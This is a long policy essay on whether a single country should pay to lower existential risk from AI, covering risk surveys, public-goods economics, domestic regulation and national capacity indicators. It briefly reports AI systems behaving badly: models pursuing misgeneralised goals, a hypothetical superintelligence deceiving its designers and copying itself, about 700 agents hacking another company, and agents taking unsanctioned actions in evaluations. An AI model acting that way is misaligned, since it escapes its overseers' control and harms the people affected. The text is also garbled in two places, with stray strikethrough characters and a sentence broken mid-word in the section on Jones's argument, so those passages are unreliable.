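# Whether it is worth one country acting alone to reduce existential risk from AI

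## What the question is and what is needed to answer it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A government can try to lower that chance with money, law or diplomacy. Its policy is a unilateral commitment if it does not require any other government to do the same.

When a country pays for AI safety research, or loses tax revenue because a new law slows down a profitable industry, its taxpayers bear the whole cost. If the policy works, it protects everyone alive, most of whom live in other countries. This is true even of a country as large as the United States. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley conclude from standard cost-benefit analysis that the United States should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They count 330 million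 Americans in a world of just under 9 billion people, so Americans would make up about 4% of the people whom an American policy protects (330 ÷ 9,000 = 3.7%, own arithmetic).

### What existential risk from AI means

Shulman and Thornley use the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe, which excludes any catastrophe from which humanity ever recovers, even after many thousands of years. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next 100 years at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 1 in 1,000. Estimates of catastrophic risk and existential risk are therefore not interchangeable, whether the risk comes from nuclear war or AI.

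One route to catastrophe is misuse, in which people deliberately use powerful AI to cause widespread harm. The usual example is a biological attack. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) imagines somebody using a future chatbot to design an extremely lethal virus whose symptoms take three weeks to appear. Jones thinks nuclear weapons have been manageable because they are so rare, and the worry is that AI could give many more people comparable power. AI companies already receive requests that point in this direction. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) describes how Anthropic, an American developer, blocked a request for help in making the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. That is still far from causing extinction, and the same article cites a report by the RAND Corporation, a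 research institute, in which humans still oversee and carry out any such attack.

Humans could lose control of AI even if nobody intends harm. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour that looks right, and a system can earn the reward while pursuing something else. Shulman and Thornley describe a model that learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right of the stage; when the coin was somewhere else, the model still headed right. This is harmless in a game, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains how the same problem might be dangerous in artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. More resources help with almost any goal, and a shutdown thwarts almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goal would have reason to gather resources,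 deceive its designers and spread copies of itself. Human deaths could then be a by-product. There is some evidence for the milder parts of this scenario. In the summer of 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents hacked into another company to solve a problem, as the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) recounts. It is much less clear whether the whole scenario will happen. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the existential risk from power-seeking AI is large or that there is none.

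### Estimates of the risk

Many of the numbers in circulation come from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives the spread of their answers from 2023. AI Impacts ran another round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026; the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises it. A standing panel of experts gave the forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Shulman and Thornley collect older figures from Ord and from Joseph Carlsmith, another philosopher. People with experience inside the AI companies have lately added their own, which appear in the Los Angeles Times, in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety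 risk* and in Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Period | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No end date | Median 5%, mean 16.2%; middle 90% of answers from 0% to 70% | Kauk |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | No end date | Median 10%, mean 18.3%; about a quarter said 25% or more | Portfolio |
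| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 10% | Shulman and Thornley |
| Joseph Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe | Before 2070 | Over 10% | Shulman and Thornley |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, 2026 | Extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% | Los Angeles Times |
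| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Extinction | No end date | At least 10% | The Jerusalem Post |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | No end date | About 50% | Klainerman |

The 10% estimates in the table measure different things. Ord's 10% covers a century. If the risk is the same in every decade, that is about 1% a decade (1 − 0.9^(1/10) = 1.05%, own arithmetic), so Hubinger's estimate is roughly ten times as high as Ord's, and for a narrower outcome. The expert panel's 10% is for mass death that most of humanity would survive, and it assumes rapid AI progress. Looser definitions give higher estimates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, but "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.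 Others give no number. According to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano spoke in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

Even people who answer the same question disagree widely. In the 2023 data, the mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. A ministry that multiplies the risk by the value of avoiding it would therefore get a result more than three times as large if it used the mean instead of the median. Kauk also notes that the estimates of superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) and specialists in the subject differ by roughly a factor of ten.

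The researchers who answer these surveys may also be unrepresentative. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for its latest round and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. Portfolio reports that the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading companies, which publish less and less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. The answers also date from December 2024, when only 34% of respondents preferred a slower pace. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The two surveys' samples and questions differ, so this is weak evidence that researchers have changed their minds, but it is a reason not to treat the 2024 figures as current opinion.

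Wording also matters, though perhaps less for this question than for others. Respondents in the 2024 round gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but that it would be possible to automate every occupation only by 2098, though the two sound like nearly the same event. On extinction, AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four wordings in 2023 produced similar answers, with a median of 5% on three of them and 10% on the other. This answers the criticism that one odd question produced the result, but it does not show that the respondents know the answer.

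Some critics reject the exercise. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told CityNews that the doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and help the companies recruit. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that speculative scenarios distract from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. For a finance ministry, the second complaint is about what else the money could buy, and a critic can make it without thinking the risk is low.

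AI systems don't offer an independent check either. Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question and got a median answer of 10%, with much less variation than among humans. But 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like, and Kauk concludes that the answers probably reflect what people have written.

More fundamentally, nobody can check any of these numbers against past frequencies. About 41,000 people a year died on American roads over the past decade, so a forecast of next year's deaths can be based on a record. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have come about once a century, which gives a chance of roughly 1% a year. Human extinction has no such record, and nobody would survive to compile one. Shulman and Thornley turn instead to near-misses, statistical models and trends in technology. These are evidence, but turning them into a percentage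 takes a lot of judgement. Waiting does not help much either. The expert panel gave a 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, and reaching 2030 without one would be consistent with both forecasts.

The estimates can support the claim that the risk is not negligible, but they cannot show whether it is 2% or 20%. A ministry can often assess a policy without knowing which. It can work out the break-even risk reduction, which is the smallest cut in risk at which the policy's benefits equal its cost, and then judge whether a cut of that size is believable.

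### The economics of paying for a global benefit

A lower existential risk is a global public good, which means that every country benefits whether or not it helped to pay. If a programme costs $10 billion and is worth $2 billion to each of ten countries, the total benefit is $20 billion, but a country that pays for it alone loses $8 billion (own arithmetic). Each country does best when the others pay, because it then gets its $2 billion benefit without paying. Doing less because others' efforts already protect you is called free riding, and if every country does it, the programme never happens. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion programme that would be too expensive for the United States alone but worth the money for a coalition that shared the cost.

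Acting alone can still be worth it for a country. If the same programme were worth $12 billion to one large country, that country would gain $2 billion by paying the full $10 billion cost (own arithmetic), even if other countries benefited without paying.

Governments use the value of a statistical life (VSL) to judge what a programme is worth in money. The VSL is the total that a group of people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death that add up to one expected life saved. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million to save one expected life, so the VSL is $10 million. Researchers estimate it by asking people directly, or by looking at what people pay for smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. According to Shulman and Thornley, the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021,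 with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Jones applies a VSL of $10 million to AI, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head.

I̶t̶ ̶i̶s̶

 worth being a little suspicious of that multiplication. The evidence behind a VSL usually concerns risks of around 1 in 10,000, and somebody who would pay $1,000 to remove a risk of that size cannot necessarily find $100,000 to remove one a hundred times as big.

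Timing also matters, since governments discount later benefits, partly because the money could earn a return elsewhere and partly because people prefer good things sooner. Shulman and Thornley report that American agencies are told to use rates of 3% and 7% a year. A benefit of $1 billion in ten years is worth $744 million today at 3% and $508 million at 7%; in fifty years, it is worth $228 million and $34 million (own arithmetic, dividing by 1.03 or 1.07 once for each year). The choice of rate therefore matters far more on Ord's time horizon than on Hubinger's.

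Cost-effectiveness is the reduction in risk per unit of money spent, while cost-benefit analysis compares a policy's cost with the money value of what it achieves. If programme A costs $1 billion and cuts the risk by 0.01 percentage points, and programme B costs $3 billion and cuts it by 0.02 points, A is more cost-effective. But if the country values each 0.01-point reduction at $0.8 billion, A still costs more than it is worth (own arithmetic). A ministry can use a cost-effectiveness ranking to decide what to buy first, but it needs a cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to buy anything.

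### Leading, lowering the risk, and getting value for money

The ministry's problem then fits on one line:

net benefit = (cut in risk × value to the country of each unit cut) − cost

Any estimate of how much a country reduces the risk by acting alone has to include the effects of other countries' responses. People often confuse three questions about acting alone: whether a country can lead, whether its action lowers the risk, and whether the result is worth what the country gives up.

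Leading other countries matters here only to the extent that it reduces the risk. Twenty governments might copy a country's AI law, but if the law does not affect the dangerous systems, the risk stays the same. A country can also reduce the risk without any other government following it, for example by funding a safety technique that developers abroad adopt because it is useful. Even a real reduction in risk may not be worth what the country gives up to achieve it.

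"The risk is 10%, so we must act" confuses the size of the risk with the size of the cut. A country that cannot affect a 10% risk buys nothing with its money, whereas one that can remove a tenth of a 1% risk buys 0.1 percentage points. Jones argues, in an interview with Stanford GSB (2026), that even a 1% probability would justify action on an economically large scale. That seems right to me̶

ntion only with a condition attached: the action has to work. "We are too small to matter" makes a different mistake, since a small country's tiny cut can still be worth having if it costs very little.

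How much a country can do depends partly on where companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. As of October 2026, according to Rendall and colleagues, the United States and China are at the forefront, and Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. The US government has already used its position. On 12 June 2026 it ordered a suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. More developers work below the frontier, and in November 2026 Kauk could access models from 33 developers through a single commercial service. By this account, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Singapore are AI middle powers, countries that have no frontier developer of their own but have some influence over how AI is built or used.

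## What one country can do alone and how that changes a global risk

A government acting alone has seven main ways to lower the risk from AI. Each rests on an assumption that could be false.

| Measure | How it could lower the risk | Main cost | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund safety research | Researchers find ways to make AI systems do what people intend, or to notice when they don't | Grants, salaries and compute (the processing power used to train and run AI systems) | Money speeds up the discovery, and developers use it |
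| Test models | A public body looks for dangerous abilities so that somebody can act on them | Specialist staff and secure facilities | Developers give access, the tests find the danger, and somebody can act |
| Regulate domestic developers | The law makes companies take precautions | Compliance costs, slower products and lost tax revenue | Dangerous development happens in the country and mostly stays there |
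| Restrict exports of chips or equipment | Foreign developers get less compute | Lost sales and possible retaliation | The country controls a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that one country can restrict it |
| Prohibit ASI development at home | Domestic companies stop before they build it | The lost benefits of ASI, and perhaps of systems just short of it | Officials can tell where the line is, and nobody abroad crosses it instead |
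| Convene other states | Governments agree on tests, standards or limits | Diplomats' time and concessions on other issues | The governments that matter turn up and keep their word |
| Strengthen defences against misuse | Vaccines, disease surveillance and cybersecurity limit the damage from an attack | Public spending, much of it useful without AI | Defence can keep up with attack |

A test, for example, produces useful information, but it lowers the risk only if a developer or regulator acts on it. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen incidents across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions with no frontier developer and found that almost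 none of their evaluation bodies has the power to act on what it finds.

The United States has far more legal options. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* lists the Defense Production Act (which lets the president direct private industry for national defence), export rules, emergency economic powers and conditions on federal funding among the more promising existing powers. But these powers help only while the government wants to use them. In 2023 an American order required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how this oversight disappeared when the administration changed. A ministry that counts a measure's benefits over thirty years should account for the chance that the next government will end it.

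A ban on ASI is the most drastic option. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue for a worldwide halt. They regard loss of control as the default outcome if companies build ASI soon. They want governments first to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work on demand. Restricting compute is the obvious way to do this, since training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips. But they list how international a halt needs to be, and how quickly, as an open research question, and the answer matters a lot to a country considering a ban on its own.

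Barnett and Scher are also pessimistic about relying on better defences, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. But even if defence isn't enough, that is little reason to refuse to stockpile vaccines, which would also be useful in an ordinary pandemic.

### How national efforts add up

Whether a country's effort changes the global risk depends on how it combines with everyone else's. The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out three rules for this. If country i makes an effort xᵢ, the amount of protection X that everybody gets could be:

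- the total: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- the best single effort: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- the weakest effort: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Scott Barrett, another economist, applies these rules to countries. Greenhouse gas cuts follow the total rule, because cutting a tonne has the same effect wherever it happens. The discovery of a polio vaccine follows the best-effort rule, since one country's discovery served the whole world. Eradicating a disease follows the weakest-effort rule, because the disease can spread again if a single country fails to eliminate it.

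Suppose that five countries make efforts of 10, 6, 2, 1 and 1, and that somebody has 3 more units to add. It makes a big difference where the 3 units go (own arithmetic):

| | Total | Best effort | Weakest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| One of the last two countries adds 3 | 23 | 10 | 1 |
| The leading country adds 3 | 23 | 13 | 1 |
| The 3 units go to the three weakest countries, to level them up | 23 | 10 | 2.33 |

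The small country has raised its effort from 1 to 4. Under the total rule, everyone gets 15% more protection. Under the other two rules, protection doesn't change, because the small country is still far behind the leader and the other country with an effort of 1 still sets the minimum. The small country would have to add more than 9 to affect the best effort.

The last row suggests that, under the weakest-effort rule, a country can act alone by spending money in other countries. For example, in the figures that Barrett cites, smallpox eradication was worth about $150 million a year to the United States, mostly because it could stop vaccinating. International assistance to the programme totalled $98 million over about ten years. The United States could have paid all of it and recovered the money in about eight months (98 ÷ 150 = 0.65 years, own arithmetic). Even so, the programme was short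 of money throughout and nearly failed.

A best-effort good needs only one willing country, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, found that underprovision tends to be worse when only the best effort counts than when everyone's efforts add up. It tends to be milder when only the weakest effort counts. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this on people in the laboratory and got the predicted results. The intuition is that anyone who slacks off when only the smallest contribution counts reduces their own protection too, whereas everyone except the leader can give nothing and lose nothing when only the largest counts.

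Inequality between countries can help get a best-effort good supplied, because one country may value the good enough to pay for all of it, like the large country with the $10 billion programme. According to Barrett, polio vaccines were worth their full cost to the United States. Vaccines for tropical diseases often aren't worth their full cost to any one country, because the countries that suffer from these diseases are poor, so developing the vaccines takes coordination or aid.

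Real cases are often less clear-cut than Hirshleifer's best-shot and weakest-link rules. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) treats those rules as extremes. Between them are "better shot" cases, where the largest efforts count for more, and "weaker link" cases, where the smallest do, though the other efforts still count in both.

### Asteroids and what it costs to find them

Asteroid detection is probably the clearest case of one country paying to protect everybody from an existential risk. Since 1998, American-funded efforts have discovered more than 98% of the roughly 30,000 known asteroids and comets that come near the Earth's orbit, according to *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*. Other countries get the results free, because an international clearing house notifies observers worldwide of new discoveries and NASA publishes its orbit calculations online.

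Planetary defence costs the United States little. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) requests $304.2 million for it in the 2026 financial year, or about 92 cents per American ($304.2 million ÷ 330 million people, own arithmetic). Most of this, $266.3 million, was for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will search for dangerous asteroids. Congress gave the telescope $300 million instead, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. The Space Review's *An asteroid's threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025) gives autumn 2027 as the earliest launch date, and NASA expected the whole planetary defence budget to drop to $81 million in 2028.

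NASA's planetary defense budget grew partly for reasons other than concern for humanity. The Planetary Society's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* reports that NASA used plans to send astronauts to an asteroid to justify two early funding increases, from $3.8 million to $20 million and then to $40 million. A country can build a global public good because it serves some other national purpose, and the result protects people just as well.

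The United States doesn't detect asteroids alone. Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi* notes contributions from Europe, Japan and China, although Professor Mainzer, testifying to Congress in favour of NEO Surveyor, described asteroid detection as a problem "that no one else can solve". Detection is closer to Cornes's "better shot" because a Japanese telescope can find an asteroid that the Americans missed.

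Asteroids are also much easier to deal with than AI because nobody is creating the risk. Companies can make money by building AI, and governments worry that their rivals will get it first.

### Which rule applies to each AI measure

Safety research looks most like asteroid detection. If one laboratory works out how to make an ASI reliably do what people want and publishes the method, other laboratories don't have to rediscover it. AI Impacts (2016) applied Barrett's categories to ASI and classified the technical problems as "single best effort". It expected governments to make a substantial attempt to solve them if they weren't racing each other. The article assumed that governments would lead the development of ASI, but so far companies have led it.

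A new AI safety method protects nobody until developers use it, unlike an asteroid catalogue, which works even if the rest of the world ignores it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that companies may not adopt a safety measure even when everybody agrees it would be beneficial, because shareholders press them to cut corners and each company can free ride on the others' caution. So discovery follows the best-effort rule, but adoption follows something closer to the total rule. Suppose a method halves the risk from any system that uses it, and the developers who adopt it account for 60% of the risk. Total risk then falls by 30% (0.5 × 0.6, own arithmetic). If the method makes systems slower or more expensive, adoption could be much lower.

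This objection seems right, but it affects some research more than others. Developers don't need a law to make them adopt a method that also makes their product more reliable. Barrett similarly argues that once enough countries have adopted a climate technology, the others may find it in their own interest to follow, which makes enforcement unnecessary. A funder that wants to act alone therefore has a reason to prefer research that developers would want to use anyway, even if other research looks more promising in theory.

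A government may also not want to publish some of its safety work. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) identifies a tension between sharing safety advances and limiting the spread of AI capabilities with military or security implications. For instance, a detailed account of how a model helped to design a pathogen would be useful to other testers, but also to anyone trying to make the pathogen. If a country keeps such work secret, the work protects only the systems that country can reach.

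Testing is a "better shot" case. Once one institute has shown that a model is dangerous, others don't need to show it again, but several institutes will find more problems than one. Like research, testing only helps if somebody else acts on the results.

Preventing ASI is at the other extreme. If a single ASI with the wrong goals could end human life, and one capable country refuses to stop, it may make little difference that every other country did. AI Impacts puts goods of this kind in a separate category, "mutual restraint", taken from Barrett's later work, with the non-use of nuclear weapons as an example. It discusses countries refraining from using ASI to capture its benefits for themselves, but a ban on building ASI has the same structure.

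A unilateral ban on building superintelligence could still help if the leading country adopts it. The ban might delay superintelligence, and having fewer developers might mean fewer chances for something to go wrong. The length of the delay depends on how far behind the other countries are and how badly they want to catch up. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they recommend that the United States prioritise both unilateral and cooperative safety efforts. A ban in a small country with no prospect of building superintelligence would have almost no effect on either that country or the global risk.

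How well one country's restrictions on chip exports work depends on who else can supply the chips or the equipment to make them. A country that controls the only source of a machine needed to make chips can restrict supply on its own until someone builds an alternative. If three countries can supply the machine, buyers can go to whichever is least strict, so the restriction is only as strong as that country's rules.

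Among defences against misuse, designing a vaccine follows the best-effort rule, but stopping the release of an engineered virus follows the weakest-effort rule, because a virus released in any country threatens all of them. For this reason, Barrett expects countries to underspend on preventing bioterrorism and to spend more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. That is sensible from a purely national point of view, since the people who pay for the stockpile get the doses.

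Any government can convene a meeting, but the result depends on what the meeting is about. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, Robert de Neufville (2021) summarizes a review he wrote with Seth Baum, also of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. He explains that some AI problems depend mainly on a single actor, while others need many actors to contribute. He also separates problems where each actor's interests line up with the group's, such as agreeing on a common AI platform, from those where they conflict, such as a race. A host can do a lot when interests line up, because everyone wants a standard and somebody has to propose one, but in a race each participant gains by ignoring what it agreed to.

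De Neufville and Baum consider government regulation, private markets and self-organised communities as solutions, and conclude that none of them will solve every AI problem. None of the seven measures will either. If a country spends its whole budget on research, developers can still ignore the results, and regulation without research can only require methods that already exist.

### How much a domestic law can do

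Regulation of domestic developers is the measure most often dismissed on the grounds that companies will simply leave. Relocation, the movement of restricted activity to countries without the restriction, is a real problem, but it is possible to put it into a formula:

effect = share of frontier development under the country's law × reduction in risk there × (1 − share that relocates)

For a country with a large share, take the United States. The London think tank Chatham House gives $110 billion for reported private AI investment there and $98 billion for AI investment expected in China in 2025. This would put the American share of the two countries' combined spending at 53% (110 ÷ 208, own arithmetic). The two figures don't cover quite the same things, and most AI spending doesn't go on frontier models, so 50% is only a round number to work with. Suppose that an American law cuts the risk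 from the developers it covers by 20%, and that a quarter of the development moves abroad:

0.50 × 0.20 × (1 − 0.25) = 7.5%

Now suppose that a country with 1% of frontier development passes the same law, with the same relocation:

0.01 × 0.20 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.15%

If the global risk from frontier AI is 10%, the American law reduces it by 0.75 percentage points and the small country's law by 0.015 (all figures are own calculations from assumed inputs). Companies may also be more willing to leave the small country because they have less to lose by going. If 80% of the activity relocates, the small country's effect falls to a 0.04% relative reduction in the risk. A country with no frontier development achieves no reduction, however strict its law.

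Relocation has to be very high before it wipes out most of the benefit of a large country's law. Even if half of American development left, the effect would still be 5%. But the formula works only if relocated development is as dangerous as before, and it could be more dangerous in a place with worse security and no inspectors. If the quarter that leaves becomes 10% riskier, the effect of the American law is 0.50 × (0.20 × 0.75 − 0.10 × 0.25) = 6.25%. The law would do more harm than good only if relocation made that quarter more than 60% riskier (0.15 ÷ 0.25, own arithmetic).

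A more serious problem is that the formula uses the total rule, which treats half of frontier development as half of the risk. If most of the danger comes from the two or three most advanced developers, and all of them are American, 50% is too low. If any developer anywhere could cause the catastrophe, and would eventually reach that point, the law mainly delays it, and 7.5% is too high. A ministry should use the country's share of the risk, for which its share of development is only a rough substitute.

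For countries with almost no frontier development, the phrase "under the country's law" matters most in the formula, because a law can also cover foreign companies that want to sell in the country. Few governments have tried this. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the provisions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied are legally binding, and that none of the jurisdictions outside the European Union legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

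They also report a disagreement about whether even the EU's rules change what foreign developers do. On one view, a company can sell the same model everywhere and just give its European customers more paperwork, so the reduction in risk is close to zero. On the other, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and making a separate model for each market is expensive, so companies that sign the code follow it worldwide. If the second view is right, a fairly weak rule could reduce risk more than a strict one that covers very little development. A code that covered half of frontier development and cut the risk there by only 2% would reduce the overall risk by 1% (0.50 × 0.02, own arithmetic), more than six times the effect of the small country's strict law. The Netherlands has a say in the EU's code as a member, although it is then no longer acting alone. The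 United Kingdom and Singapore would have to rely on developers wanting access to their markets enough to comply with their rules.

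## Economic and technological indicators of a country's capacity to lead

The American law in the example above has fifty times the effect of the small country's law because it covers fifty times as much frontier development. Share of development is only one indicator of whether a country can lead on AI. Each indicator matters for only some of the seven measures, so a country can look weak on most indicators and still be well placed to carry out a useful measure.

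Most of the figures below come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of AI statistics. The compute shares come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and the supply-chain row draws on the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*. The information on the UK's AI Security Institute comes from DSIT, the British technology department, and the budget of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), comes from the think tank IFP. The research paper counts are Stanford HAI's, as reported in CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. The GDP figures are rounded International Monetary Fund estimates. A dash means the source gives no figure for that country.

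| Indicator | United States | China | United Kingdom | Netherlands | Singapore | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, 2025 | $31 trillion | $19 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $0.6 trillion | International Monetary Fund |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | $5.9bn | – | $1.8bn | Stanford HAI |
| Public AI spending, 2013–24 unless stated | $20.4bn in grants, contracts and other agreements | $184bn from state guidance funds, 2000–2023 | $1.6bn in contracts | 38 contracts | – | Stanford HAI |
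| Hosts a frontier developer, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Schwab and colleagues |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 1 | – | – | Stanford HAI |
| Share of AI compute acquired since 2022 (published October 2026) | 72% | About 10% | – | – | – | Epoch AI |
| Main chokepoint, 2026 | Design of advanced chips | Rare earths | – | Machines for making advanced chips | – | Council on Foreign Relations |
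| Papers on responsible AI, 2025 | 394 | 812 | – | – | – | CIW |
| Government model testers, 2026 | CAISI, $15m operational budget | – | AI Security Institute, over 100 technical staff | – | – | IFP; DSIT |

### Economic indicators

GDP is the value of what a country produces in a year, and so a rough guide to how much its government could raise in tax. It matters for measures a government pays for directly, namely safety research, testing and defences against misuse. But some of these cost very little relative to any of the five economies, so GDP has more to do with how much a country should spend than with whether it can afford to start. Singapore, for example, could fund ten bodies, each with CAISI's budget, for $150 million a year, or 0.025% of its GDP (150 million ÷ 600 billion, own arithmetic).

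Fiscal room is how much more a government could spend without getting into trouble with its lenders or taxpayers. It matters most for commitments that last decades, such as vaccine stockpiles. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that many advanced economies already have large, growing deficits and struggle to finance their priorities. The usual indicator, gross debt, can be very misleading. Singapore's gross debt exceeds its annual output, but the government invests what it borrows and owns more than it owes.

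Market size determines how much a foreign developer would lose by refusing to sell in the country, which gives the government some leverage over companies that "it cannot license or tax" (Schwab and colleagues). Suppose that complying with a rule would cost a developer $300 million a year if it built a separate model for one market, or $200 million if it changed its model everywhere. A developer that makes $2 billion a year in that market will change the model everywhere, but one that makes $50 million will leave. In either case, the developer would comply with a rule that required only $5 million of paperwork, but the model would stay the same (own arithmetic from assumed figures). A small market may therefore be able to enforce only rules that don't affect the model.

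The worldwide result is called the Brussels Effect, after the EU's success in spreading its rules abroad. Schwab and colleagues explain that once companies had rebuilt their data storage and processing systems to comply with the EU's data protection law, they had no economic reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. They also cite Anton Leicht, a policy researcher who argues against expecting the same for AI. He says that this kind of regulation worked when few people paid attention to it, that enforcing European rules against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that governments without such developers should concentrate on how people use AI. He seems to me too pessimistic about rules that are cheap to apply worldwide, but his argument is a good reason not to assume that a big market is enough to spread rules abroad.

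A country's capacity to lead depends more on how many customers it has than on the share of its people who use AI. According to Stanford HAI, about 61% of people in Singapore use generative AI, against 28.3% in the United States. But Singapore has only about 6 million people, so it has under 4 million users, while the United States has more than 90 million (0.61 × 6 million = 3.7 million; 0.283 × 330 million = 93 million, own arithmetic). The Netherlands can draw on the size of the whole EU market, but only for rules that the EU adopts.

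Private AI investment is a rough guide to how much AI development happens in a country, and therefore to how much a domestic law or ban could cover. Stanford HAI counts financing deals, such as venture capital, for AI companies that have raised over $1.5 million since 2013. This leaves out government money and what established companies spend from their own revenue. Google alone reported more than $150 billion of capital expenditure in 2025. If China's guidance funds had spread their $184 billion evenly over 24 years, they would have added $7.7 billion a year to China's $12.4 billion of private investment. American private investment, at $285.9 billion, would still be 14 times the Chinese total (own arithmetic). The real gap in spending is probably much smaller, because big Chinese companies also pay for AI out of revenue.

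Public AI spending is an imperfect indicator of a country's capacity for research and testing because it is hard to compare across countries. Stanford HAI includes grants for the United States but not for Europe, where it often has to use the maximum value of a contract instead of the amount spent. On contracts alone, the United States spent $690 million in 2024 and the UK committed $454 million, a much smaller gap than the totals in the table suggest. Most of this money may have nothing to do with safety. The Department of Defense accounted for 74% of American spending on contracts and similar agreements in 2024. The UK has backed a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to support the domestic industry, and a ministry that counted this as safety spending could be counting money that speeds up AI.

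Dependence on foreign suppliers limits how strictly a government can regulate AI. American models received 93% of visits to the major American and Chinese chatbots in August 2025, according to RAND research cited by the Council on Foreign Relations. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that companies could cut weaker states off from models or compute in a dispute over regulation. A British minister considering a strict rule has to take this risk seriously, particularly after Washington suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models in June. But import figures don't measure how much suppliers depend on other countries. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, relies on Chinese minerals, and American developers rely on Taiwanese factories.

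### Technological indicators

Whether a country hosts a frontier developer matters for domestic regulation and for a ban on ASI. Schwab and colleagues count a developer as frontier if it trains models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in a Californian law, and assign it to the country where it is headquartered. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere both build general-purpose models but fall below this threshold.

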